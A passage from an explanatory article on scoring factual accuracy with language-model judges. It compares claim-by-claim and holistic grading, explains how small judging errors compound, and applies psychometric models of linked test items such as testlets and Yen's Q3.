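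A judge can also miss almost all time errors of one kind while its total error count looks right. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a language model built timelines from 52 psychiatric patients' notes. People found 608 time errors and the judge found 602, but the judge missed 169 of the 175 cases in which the timeline gave an event a more specific time than it should have. These errors are about single events, so checking claims one at a time doesn't explain why the judge missed them.

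### How common are these errors in ordinary answers?

MontageLie's lies were designed to defeat claim lists, so they show that the weakness is real but not how often it matters. *DIAL-SUMMER* is better evidence of that, because its errors arose naturally when Llama 3.3 70B summarised conversations. About 24% of the summaries gave turns in the wrong order or confused the speakers. A claim list can catch confused speakers, because that error makes a single claim false, so at most about 24% of the summaries had an error that only order reveals. Many of these errors were also mild. Typically, a person made a request, the assistant asked for details and the person gave them, but the summary put the details before the assistant's question.

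In GAMUT, 17% of the 1,813 everyday questions call for a process in the right order, and 6% call for an explicit relationship between things, such as a comparison. A model could get the order or relationship wrong on these questions, but the percentages don't measure how often that happens.

The *VeriFact* annotators' averages of 24.5 extracted claims and 1.24 lost relations per answer can be used to estimate roughly how a score would change. Suppose that 10% of the claims and 20% of the relations are false. Including the relations would lower precision only from 90% to 89.5%. But there would be about one false relation for every four answers, and an all-or-nothing score based only on the extracted claims would pass any answer whose only error was a false relation.

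## Does grading the whole answer at once work better?

GPT-4o mini did better on the shuffled-event tests when it read the whole text than when it checked single claims, but Zheng and colleagues had designed the false texts to defeat claim-by-claim checking. Results on more ordinary errors are mixed. Grading the whole answer at once is cheaper and better at detecting omissions. Splitting the answer into claims usually catches more false statements and shows where they are, but it also tends to reject more answers that contain none.

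### Four instructions for the same judge

Zhang (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. A judge received a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and labeled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. Each verdict took a single call, and only the instructions changed across the four versions. The first told the judge to split the answer into claims and look for each in the reference. The second told it to assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail holistically, without listing claims. The third told it to split the reference into claims and look for each in the answer. The fourth told it to do both kinds of splitting.

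The three datasets in the comparison don't come with such labels, so Zhang constructed them for 200 questions from each. Each question had two answers, one of which copied the reference exactly and was labeled supported. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the other answer was usually such a misconception and was labeled unsupported. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with a list of answers. In both, the other answer contained only half of what the reference listed and was labeled partially supported.

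The table averages results from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, the three judges that ran all four versions. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| What the judge splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.2% | 63.1% | 95.2% | 517 |
| Nothing (holistic) | 95.6% | 75.6% | 99.4% | 442 |
| The reference | 97.1% | 92.5% | 99.6% | 568 |
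| Both | 97.6% | 81.9% | 98.8% | 764 |

On ASQA, holistic grading beat splitting the answer by 7.25 to 15.5 points, depending on the judge, and splitting the reference beat holistic grading by 12.5 to 21.3 points. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as holistic grading for all four judges, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested only with holistic grading and splitting the answer.

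An ASQA question about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution shows why. The half-answer gives only the date of ratification. A judge that splits this answer into claims finds only one, matches it to the reference and has nothing left to check. A judge that splits the reference also lists the amendment's passage by Congress and sees that the answer omits it. GPT-4.1 labelled 16% of ASQA's half-answers correctly when it split the answer, about 47% when it graded the whole answer at once and 87% when it split the reference.

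The comparison was slightly unfair because the holistic instructions mentioned completeness and the instructions for splitting the answer did not. Zhang therefore tried splitting instructions that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On a sample of 50 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with these instructions, compared with 88% to 94% for three holistic versions. Telling a judge to look for omissions seems to help little if the judge only has a list of what the answer contains.

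Splitting the answer can still measure truth well. The half-answers contain nothing false, so a FActScore of 100% would be correct for them.

### A different label reverses the order

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand. These labels differed from the constructed ones for nine answers, all ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered supported because what they did say was correct. Splitting the answer matched the hand labels on 54 or 55 answers, holistic grading on 52 or 53, and splitting the reference on 50 to 52. The three methods had ranked in the opposite order with the constructed labels.

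Gaps of one or two answers could easily be chance, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. The reversal is still instructive because it follows from what the labels mean, since a judge that is good at noticing omissions will disagree with anyone who doesn't count them as faults. So an evaluator should decide whether a score means "nothing here is false" or "nothing is missing" before choosing what to split.

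Splitting the reference can also be too strict for answers that a model writes freely. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote their own answers to 50 ASQA questions, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. Many of those answers probably did omit something, since nobody had checked that they were complete.

The main experiment also has narrower limits. Half of its answers were word-for-word copies of the reference, the judge never had to search for evidence, and most answers were far shorter than a biography. The experiment also didn't separate linked claims from unlinked ones.

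Some benchmarks split the reference in advance. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts wrote and verified a list of short assertions that a good answer about a document should contain. Three judges check each assertion against the answer, and the majority decides. Using an expert-written list avoids errors from automatic splitting, but a false claim in the answer lowers the score only if it conflicts with an assertion on the list.

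### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Hu, Long and Wang (*Decomposition Dilemmas*, 2024) asked whether splitting a text into claims improves the verdict on the whole text. Their decompose-then-verify pipeline gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply. The text passes if the result is above 0.5.

They chose the harmonic mean because, if the lowest score were used, a single mistaken check could make a text fail. Suppose nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.10. The lowest score is 0.10, so the text would fail, but the harmonic mean is 0.51, so it just passes. If two of the ten claims score 0.10, the harmonic mean drops to 0.35 and the text fails. The drawback is that a text with one real error may also pass.

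The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. WICE consists of sentences from Wikipedia, and FELM of short ChatGPT answers.

| Texts | Checking model | No splitting | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
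| FELM | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On single sentences, splitting mostly helped the weaker checker, AlignScore, and always hurt the stronger one, MiniCheck. On the longer FELM answers, it helped MiniCheck slightly. With only 184 of these answers, gains of two points could be due to chance, but GPT-4o mini's loss of more than seven points with FActScore's prompt is less likely to be.

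Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let *A* be the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, *k*ₒ the complexity of the original text and *k*_d that of the claims. If *e* is the chance that one search misleads the checker, and *E* the combined chance of a misleading search or a bad split across all the claims, the gain from splitting is

$$A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e)$$

As a made-up example, suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak checker that gets 60% of whole texts and 80% of small claims right improves from 57% to 68% when texts are split into claims. A strong checker that gets 85% of whole texts and 90% of small claims right falls from 81% to 77%, because the claims are only slightly easier for it than the whole text. Hu and colleagues did not measure *E*, but they found that lengthening the WICE texts turned MiniCheck's losses from splitting into small gains.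 In another test, they told GPT-4o to split texts of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of claims. The best number was never larger than the number of sentences, whereas FActScore's prompt often produces several claims per sentence.

They sorted splitting errors into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Omitted context | A key detail is missing, or a link such as a cause or contrast |
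| Ambiguity | A claim says "he" or "this event" without identifying whom or what |
| Over-splitting | Claims repeat one another or break up simple facts |
| Changed meaning | A claim adds or contradicts something in the text |

FActScore's prompt tended to split answers too finely, while VeriScore's splitter tended to omit context. When GPT-4o listed such errors and then corrected the split, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on FELM with FActScore's prompt rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than without splitting. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from badly split claims rather than from splitting itself.

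Newer judges handle complicated text better, so splitting it is probably worthwhile less often now. This is consistent with TriQua's comparison on short claims, in which a judge that read the whole claim did slightly better.

A judge can also see the separate claims without losing their context. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, asked models whether a photograph supported a sentence. Judging the sentence's claims in isolation did worse than judging the whole sentence. Listing the claims together, as parts of one sentence, did slightly better than judging it whole (75.7% against 75.4%). The two better methods often failed on different sentences, and a small program trained to predict the right label from twelve such verdicts reached 80.3%, against 76.9% for a majority vote. The sentences were short descriptions of pictures, so the result is only suggestive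 for long answers, but it is a reason to try combining the methods.

### Splitting only the complicated sentences

*ElementCheck* makes the same trade-off for each sentence, using its map of the things the sentence connects. The judge checks the connections one by one only if the map has unconnected parts or two things are more than three links apart, and it is always given the full sentence. If the evidence doesn't settle some of the connections, the system rewrites them as claims and searches again.

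Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with two pipelines that always split text into claims, VeriScore and *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025). FaStfact saves time by letting the splitting model judge a claim itself when it is confident. All three used GPT-4o mini on the same 2,468 sentences from long answers. ElementCheck's balanced accuracy in telling supported sentences from the rest was 73.8%, compared with 74.4% for VeriScore and 65.1% for FaStfact. ElementCheck was clearly better than both only when the judge also had to tell refuted sentences from those with too little evidence. Its balanced accuracy was then 57.1%, compared with 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FaStfact.

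The second search seems to matter more than the choice of which sentences to split. In a version without that choice, searching again for undecided parts raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%. Choosing sentences by their maps then cut the share that needed a second search from 59% to 21%, with no loss of accuracy. But a simpler rule would save almost as much. When Wang and colleagues fixed the share of sentences to check connection by connection and left out the second search, choosing by map scored 66.1%, while choosing by length, by number of things mentioned or at random scored between 65.1% and 65.7%.

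### How small judging errors add up

Suppose an answer has *n* claims, all true, and the judge wrongly rejects a share *r* of true claims. If its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it rejects at least one claim is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 51% of perfect answers that contain 35 claims. An all-or-nothing score would therefore fail about half of these answers, while their average precision would fall only from 100% to 98%.

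| True claims wrongly rejected | 10 claims | 35 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 16% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 83% | 99% |

To fail no more than 5% of perfect 35-claim answers, the judge could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 700.

The share of perfect answers that fail depends heavily on whether the judge's errors are independent. At a 2% error rate, the judge wrongly rejects an average of 0.7 claims per perfect 35-claim answer. If every answer with errors had seven of them, only 10% of perfect answers would fail. The share could be as low as 2%, if the judge always rejects either every claim in an answer or none, or as high as 70%, if it never makes two errors in the same answer. Judges that misread a page or hold a false belief will probably make some errors together, so the true share is likely to be below the 51% expected under independence.

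Wrong acceptances raise the score, but rarely enough to offset the wrong rejections. Suppose 70% of a model's 35-claim answers are error-free and the rest contain exactly one false claim each. The judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, again independently.

| Measure | True value | Value the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 99.1% | 97.3% |
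| Error-free answers | 70% | 38% |

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that its verifier rejected too many of the Bing Chat answers, which averaged more than 30 claims each. Errors in splitting a text into claims have the same effect. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that when a text passes only if all its claims do, one bad split can make the verdict wrong even if the judge checks every claim correctly.

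Bouchard and colleagues found a related problem when they estimated confidence in whole answers. Scoring each answer by its least certain claim, instead of the average across its claims, lowered the correlation with factual precision by 0.10 to 0.17. They add that this method may still suit high-risk uses, where missing an error is worse than a false alarm.

An evaluator can correct for a judge's errors after measuring them on human-labelled examples, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. If the judge accepts a share *s* of true claims and a share *f* of false ones, and reports that a share *p* are true, the estimated true share is

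$$\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this gives (97.3 − 20) / (98 − 20), or 99.1%. The same formula works for whole answers. The judge passes 49% of error-free answers and 10% of flawed ones, so the formula corrects the reported 38% to about 70%. But dividing by the small difference between those two rates (0.39) makes any sampling error in the reported share about 2.5 times as large, compared with 1.3 times for claims. Errors in measuring *s* and *f* add further uncertainty.

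*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same measured error rates for every model without justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

### Do the verdicts agree with people?

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Google researchers Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven grading prompts on the same 402 answers, which people had labelled. An answer was acceptable only if the supplied document backed every claim that needed support. One prompt had the judge give a verdict on the whole answer, while another had it go through the answer sentence by sentence and quote the supporting text.

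| Judge | Prompt | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whole answer | 73% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sentence by sentence | 34% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole answer | 95% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sentence by sentence | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Whole answer | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Sentence by sentence | 32% | 17% |

With the whole-answer prompt, these 2024 judges accepted almost everything. When they went sentence by sentence, they caught far more bad answers, but Claude and GPT-4o also rejected many more good ones, as expected from the arithmetic above. Part of the difference comes from wording, because the sentence-by-sentence prompt also included an instruction to be "very strict". With a similar prompt that lacked this instruction, the judges accepted between 47% and 69% of bad answers, still fewer than with the whole-answer prompt.

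Newer judges are better but still depend heavily on the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compared judges with human labels on 320 answers. The published precision and recall imply that with the old prompt, GPT-5 accepted 72% of bad answers and rejected 7% of good ones. With a slightly modified prompt, it accepted 32% of bad answers and rejected 27% of good ones. The two judges chosen for the leaderboard, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the human labels on 72% and 76% of answers. Accepting every answer would have matched them on 79% but caught no errors.

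Agreement looks much better on single claims. In FaStfact, people and the system gave the same verdict (supported, unsupported or irrelevant) on 92.9% of claims, although this fell to 87.5% for biographies. The figures for claims and answers aren't directly comparable, because misjudging any one claim can make the verdict on the whole answer wrong.

Wan and colleagues also compared the final scores of five claim-splitting pipelines with a human score of 0.792, using a version of F1@K:

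| Pipeline | Score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | 7,893 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |

FaStfact's gap of 0.012 makes it look more accurate than it was, because its errors on different kinds of question cancelled out. It scored biographies 0.156 too high and one set of open-ended answers 0.114 too low. The annotators also seem to have started from FaStfact's list of claims, which would favour it. The other four pipelines, including the most expensive, all gave scores that were too high.

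### Cost and finding the error

Splitting an answer into claims need not use many more tokens than holistic grading if one call handles every step. In Zhang's experiment, it used 65 to 81 more tokens on ASQA and slightly fewer on TruthfulQA. Most of the extra computation in a full pipeline comes from repeated calls and searches. Wang and colleagues counted 125 model calls and 94 searches per long answer for SAFE, 45 calls and 34 searches for VeriScore, and 26 calls and 21 searches for ElementCheck. A holistic judge needs one call if it already has the evidence. Otherwise it must also search, and a single search is unlikely to cover an answer with 35 claims.

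An evaluator can ask a holistic judge to explain which errors it found, but the score depends only on the overall verdict, so the evaluator would have to check the explanation separately.

Smaller units can make errors easier to find. Bouchard and colleagues generated ten more answers to each question and treated a claim or sentence as more reliable if those answers agreed with it. On biographies from five models, the best methods scored a correct claim above an incorrect one in 73% to 80% of pairs. For sentences, the range was 65% to 72%. The two tasks differ in difficulty because one false detail makes a whole sentence false. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were.

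Scoring claims separately had a smaller advantage when the goal was to score the whole answer. With the two GPT models, comparing whole answers with one another predicted factual precision almost as well as averaging the scores of single claims (correlations of 0.67 against 0.68, and 0.55 against 0.56). With the other three models, averaging claim scores gave correlations 0.12 to 0.15 higher. The target was also an average over claims, which favours the claim-based method. But only claim scores made it possible to repair an answer. Deleting the less certain half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised claim accuracy from 72% to about 90%.

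### Biases of the judge

Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own model's answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. The judges also differed in how lenient they were. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of o1-mini's answers to the public questions, while GPT-4o accepted 50% of them. The leaderboard therefore averages the scores of several judges. Claim-by-claim judges can have both biases too, but a single verdict on the whole answer makes it harder to find out why two judges disagree.

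An all-or-nothing verdict also favours vague answers. In one example from the FACTS material, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, based on a detailed report on renewable energy. The answer is only that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but has some challenges. Every part of that answer has support. The leaderboard uses a separate check to disqualify answers that don't meet the user's request, and this check lowered final scores by 1% to 5%.

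Judges can also react to style. Zhang added a sentence of filler to each of 50 ASQA answers, which should not have changed any verdict. GPT-4.1 changed 10% of its verdicts when grading holistically and 6% when splitting the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 4% and 2%. These differences amount to one or two answers, so they are only weak evidence that splitting makes a judge less sensitive to style.

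## How does educational testing score linked questions?

When several exam questions are about one reading passage, a pupil who misreads the passage may get them all wrong. The claims in a biography are linked in a similar way because they all depend on the same subject. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, has methods for scoring groups of linked questions. These methods only partly suit answers in which a model chooses its own claims, because they were designed for tests in which an examiner writes the questions.

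### Ability, difficulty and the curve between them

A percentage score mixes up the pupil and the test, since 60% on a hard test may show more skill than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory separates the two. It gives each pupil an ability, θ, and each question, or item, a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

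A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Plotted against ability, these chances form an S-shape, the logistic curve. Fuller versions of the model use a steeper curve for questions that separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply (a property called "discrimination"), and allow for lucky guesses and careless slips.

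The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty would leave these chances unchanged, so the scale needs an anchor. Usually, having many pupils answer the same questions provides it.

### Where independence comes in

To estimate a pupil's ability, the model needs the probability of the pupil's whole set of results. Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, write the usual assumption as a product. If *x*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer to question *i* and 0 for a wrong one, then

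$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \theta)$$

Local independence means that, among pupils of equal ability, getting one question right is unrelated to getting another right. Results can still be related across a whole class. Suppose half the pupils are strong and get each of two questions right 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and get each right 20% of the time. In the class as a whole, 34% get both right, more than the 25% expected if the results were unrelated. Within each group, though, the results are unrelated: 64% of the strong pupils get both right, which is 80% of 80%, and 4% of the weak pupils do, which is 20% of 20%. Ability explains the whole connection, so local independence holds.

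Questions about the same reading passage break the assumption. Suppose three questions are about a passage on canals. Among pupils of equal ability, some already know about canals and others misread the opening paragraph, so their results on the three questions will be correlated for reasons other than ability.

*A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model* (Kang, Liu and Ying, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which the result on a later question always copies the result on an earlier one. Suppose all three questions have difficulty 0, and an examiner wants to know whether a pupil's ability is 1 or −1. A correct answer to one question is 2.7 times as likely if the pupil's ability is 1 (73% against 27%). For three correct answers, the product formula cubes this ratio and gives evidence of 20 to 1. But if the last two results copied the first, the evidence would still be only 2.7 to 1.

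Noventa and colleagues note that ignoring the links also inflates the questions' estimated discrimination, which is how well they separate stronger from weaker test-takers, because the model attributes the agreement among linked questions to ability. An examiner who weighted questions by these estimates would give the most weight to the most repetitive ones.

### How much reliability is lost?

Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between pupils. One way to estimate it is to split the test in half and compare the two scores. Balázs and De Boeck, in *Detecting local item dependence stemming from minor dimensions*, trace back to 1924 a warning that questions about the same material belong in the same half. Otherwise a pupil who misreads a passage loses marks in both halves, which makes the two scores agree more and inflates the reliability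 estimate.

Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, found that the traditional figures for two reading tests, each built from four passages, were "substantial overestimates". An invented test shows how this happens. It has four passages with ten questions each, and half the pupils get any given question right. Results correlate at 0.15 for two questions on the same passage and at 0.10 for two on different passages. A common estimate of reliability is

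$$\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\text{sum of the variances of the parts}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of parts. The examiner can treat the 40 questions as the parts, or the four passages.

| | 40 questions as parts | 4 passages as parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts' variances | 10.0 | 23.5 |
| Variance of the total score | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Reliability | 0.83 | 0.75 |
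| 95% margin of error, out of 40 | ±5.8 | ±7.2 |

A difference of only 0.05 between the correlations is enough to do this. The test would need about seven passages to be as reliable as it first appeared.

The size of the loss varies across real tests. Applied work has found that ignoring the links overstated a test's information by 15% at some levels of ability. Information here is one divided by the squared standard error, so the standard error was about 7% too small. The loss should be larger on tests that rely more on passages. Wainer and Thissen's *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1996) discusses a possible drop in the reliability of the SAT, the American college admissions test, after its 1994 version put more emphasis on questions about passages.

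### Testlets, and the cost of avoiding them

The term "testlet" for such a group of questions came from work on adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier results. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007), in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?*, compare this to measuring how high an athlete can jump. Trying every height from 6 inches to 12 feet would take well over a hundred hurdles, but adjusting the height after each jump finds the athlete's limit to within about an inch in fewer than ten jumps.

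An adaptive test can give some pupils hints that others don't get. In one example, a question mentions "carbon dioxide (CO2)" and a later one asks for the symbol for carbon dioxide. The hint is fair on a fixed test because everyone gets it, but on an adaptive test only some pupils see the first question.

In *CATs, Testlets, and Test Construction*, Wainer and Kiely (1986) proposed grouping questions into bundles, called testlets, so that people, not an algorithm, could design each bundle. *The origins of testlet response theory* (Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, 2010) quotes their 1987 definition, which requires a testlet's questions to concern one content area and the possible paths through them to be fixed in advance.

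An examiner could avoid the problem by asking only one question about each passage. The US military did this in the late 1980s, when it made its aptitude test adaptive. The paper version had passages of around 300 words with five questions each. Since a single question would hardly justify so much reading, the designers also cut the passages to about 120 words. Removing the links changed what this section of the test measured. Scores on the new version correlated at only 0.38 with scores on the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections, and they correlated more strongly than before with scores for word knowledge.

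Paul Rosenbaum proved in 1988 that a single ability can still explain the relations between testlets even if questions within a testlet depend on one another. The examiner can then keep all five questions and apply the product formula to whole testlets.

### Finding the links

Questions can depend on each other for many reasons. Balázs and De Boeck repeat a list that the psychometrician Wendy Yen published in 1993. It includes shared passages, tiredness, lack of time, outside help, the person marking, and questions that ask pupils to explain their previous answer.

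Yen had already devised a statistic for finding linked pairs, called *Q*₃, in 1984. It starts from the gap between each result and what the model expected. For pupil *p* and question *i*,

$$d_{pi} = x_{pi} - P(x_{pi}=1 \mid \theta_p), \qquad Q_3(i,j) = \text{correlation over pupils of } d_{pi} \text{ and } d_{pj}$$

A pupil with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly has a gap of +0.3 after a correct answer and −0.7 after a wrong one. If pupils who do better than expected on one question also tend to do better than expected on another, *Q*₃ is positive. It should be close to zero for unlinked questions.

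Balázs and De Boeck compared *Q*₃ with other statistics on simulated tests with few pupils and few questions. *Q*₃ was one of the two best for ranking pairs by the strength of their link, but a different statistic was better for deciding whether a given pair was linked. *Q*₃ also needs good estimates of ability and many test-takers. A value above about 0.06 is unlikely to be chance with 1,000 pupils, but the value has to reach about 0.4 with 25 test-takers, which would be a large number of language models to compare.

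A high *Q*₃ doesn't show why two questions are linked. Kang and colleagues describe two kinds of dependence. In underlying dependence, the questions share something besides the main ability, such as knowledge of canals. In surface dependence, they are so similar that one result more or less repeats the other. Noventa and colleagues add a third possibility, that success on one question directly affects success on the next. They cite work showing that data alone can't always distinguish an extra ability from a direct effect. The examiner has to read the questions to choose a remedy.

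### Scoring the bundle as one question

The simplest remedy adds up the results within a passage and treats the sum as a score on one larger question. Thissen, Steinberg and Mooney took this approach in 1989. One suitable model is the partial credit model. If a bundle has *m* questions, the pupil can climb *m* steps, each with its own difficulty δ, and the chance of ending with a score of *s* is

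$$P(S=s \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{s}(\theta-\delta_k)\right)}{\sum_{h=0}^{m}\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{h}(\theta-\delta_k)\right)}$$

where the sum for a score of zero is zero. The step difficulties allow for the links. The table gives the chance of each score on four questions for a pupil of ability 0, with invented difficulties.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four unlinked questions, each of difficulty 0 | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
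| Bundle with steps of 0, 0, 0 and 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Bundle with steps of 2, 0, 0 and −2 | 42% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 42% |

Strongly linked questions often produce a score of zero or four, while unlinked questions rarely do. A hard first step followed by an easy last step can produce the same pattern.

In Mara Lind's biography, the claims about the Halden Prize (C3 to C6) would form one bundle worth up to four points. The answer would earn one point for this bundle, because only C6, that it is a chemistry prize, is true, and its total would still be five out of eight. Bundling also wouldn't change the order of pupils who had all taken the same test, because both the Rasch and the partial credit model estimate ability from the total alone. It would change how much of the difference between totals the model attributes to ability.

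An evaluator without such a model could give each bundle the weight of one claim. Lind's biography would then have four correct claims and a bundle that earns a quarter of a point, for a score of 85%. If the language model added ten false details about the ceremony, the score would fall only to 81%, whereas with each claim judged separately it would fall from 62.5% to 28%. This weight is the evaluator's choice and doesn't come from the testing model.

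The bundle's score doesn't record which claims were right. An answer that gets the prize right and every detail wrong earns one point out of four, the same as an answer that invents the prize and correctly names its field, although the first is much more useful. The evaluator could define the levels differently, for example by giving no points unless C3 is true, but would then have to decide again how to treat dependent claims.

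### Giving each pupil an effect for each passage

Another remedy keeps the questions separate and adds a term for how well a particular pupil gets on with a particular passage. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, introduced this model and applied it to results from the SAT. In terms of odds, with *t* standing for the testlet that contains question *i*, it is

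$$\ln\frac{P(x_{pi}=1)}{P(x_{pi}=0)} = \theta_p - b_i + \gamma_{pt}, \qquad \gamma_{pt} \sim N(0, \sigma_t^2)$$

The effect γ is the same for all the questions on a passage, and it varies from pupil to pupil with variance σ². A pupil who knows about canals might have a γ of 1 for a passage about them, which raises a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to 73%. If σ² is zero, the model is the ordinary Rasch model.

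When σ² is 1, a pupil whose ability matches the questions' difficulty has about a 19% chance of getting all three questions on a passage right, and the same chance of getting all three wrong. If the questions were independent, each chance would be 12.5%. Bradlow and colleagues found in simulations that the amount by which precision is overstated depends on how much these effects vary and how the test groups its questions. They warn that an adaptive test, which stops once the estimated error is small enough, may stop too early if it doesn't account for the effects.

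Researchers can now apply the model without writing their own software. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.testlet* (2026) contains the same formula and can group questions by a shared task label.

The model needs a lot of data. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke point out in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that it needs enough questions per testlet to estimate the effects and enough people to estimate their variance. The usual form also allows only positive links, so it can't represent two questions where getting one right makes getting the other right less likely.

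Balázs and De Boeck add that difficulty loses its natural meaning. If a pupil's ability is two units above a question's difficulty, the formula gives an 88% chance of a correct answer, but only for a pupil with no special advantage or disadvantage on that passage. The chance averaged over all possible passage effects is 84% when σ² is 1.

For claims, the main limitation of γ is that it has no direction. It suits errors that cluster because a model has little information about Lind, but it can't represent that the claim about collecting the prize in Oslo (C5) depends on the claim that she won it (C3), rather than the reverse.

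### When one result affects the next

In models with a direct effect, the dependence has a direction, because the answer to one question affects the answer to another. For example, a test might ask who stole a letter in a story, then ask how the pupil can tell. A pupil who names the wrong thief is unlikely to answer the second question correctly.

In a model that Noventa and colleagues take from Marais and Andrich, the explanation becomes easier by an amount *d* if the pupil names the right thief, and harder by *d* if not:

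$$\ln\frac{P(\text{explanation right})}{P(\text{explanation wrong})} = \begin{cases}\theta - b_2 + d & \text{if the thief is right}\\ \theta - b_2 - d & \text{if the thief is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If a test-taker's ability equals the difficulty of both questions and *d* is 1, they have a 73% chance of giving a correct explanation if they named the right thief and a 27% chance if they named the wrong one.

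Hoskens and De Boeck proposed a different form in 1997. They gave each combination of results a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all four. They distinguished order dependency, in which an earlier question affects a later one, from combination dependency, in which two questions affect each other equally. With *b*₁ as the difficulty of naming the thief and *b*₂ as that of explaining the theft, the weights are:

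| Thief | Explanation | Order dependency | Combination dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | exp(θ − *b*₂) | exp(θ − *b*₂) |
| Right | Wrong | exp(θ − *b*₁ − *d*) | exp(θ − *b*₁) |
| Right | Right | exp(2θ − *b*₁ − *b*₂ + *d*) | exp(2θ − *b*₁ − *b*₂ + *d*) |

With the same numbers as before, order dependency gives an 88% chance of a correct explanation if the answer named the right thief and 50% if it named the wrong one. It also raises the chance of naming the right thief from 50% to 61%, although nothing about that question has changed, so the question's difficulty can no longer be interpreted in the usual way. The Marais and Andrich version leaves the chance of naming the right thief at 50%.

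Neither model quite fits C3 and C5, because both leave some chance that the dependent item is right when its parent is wrong. Lind can't have collected a prize that she never won. Noventa and colleagues have a better model for this case. They rule out the impossible combination from the start, which leaves three possibilities. If *p* is the chance that the parent claim is true and *q* the chance that the dependent claim is true given a true parent, then

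$$P(\text{neither}) = 1-p, \qquad P(\text{parent only}) = p(1-q), \qquad P(\text{both}) = pq$$

Lucky guesses and careless slips can still produce the forbidden combination in test results. A judge's mistakes in checking claims would have the same effect. Suppose 60% of parent claims are true, 70% of the claims that rest on a true parent are true, and the judge independently accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. The judge will then reject the parent and accept the dependent claim in about 6% of pairs, and each of those pairs contains a judging error. An evaluator could use such pairs to find verdicts to recheck. As with the rules for scoring dependent claims, the evaluator would first have to separate the claim about the prize from the claim about its year.

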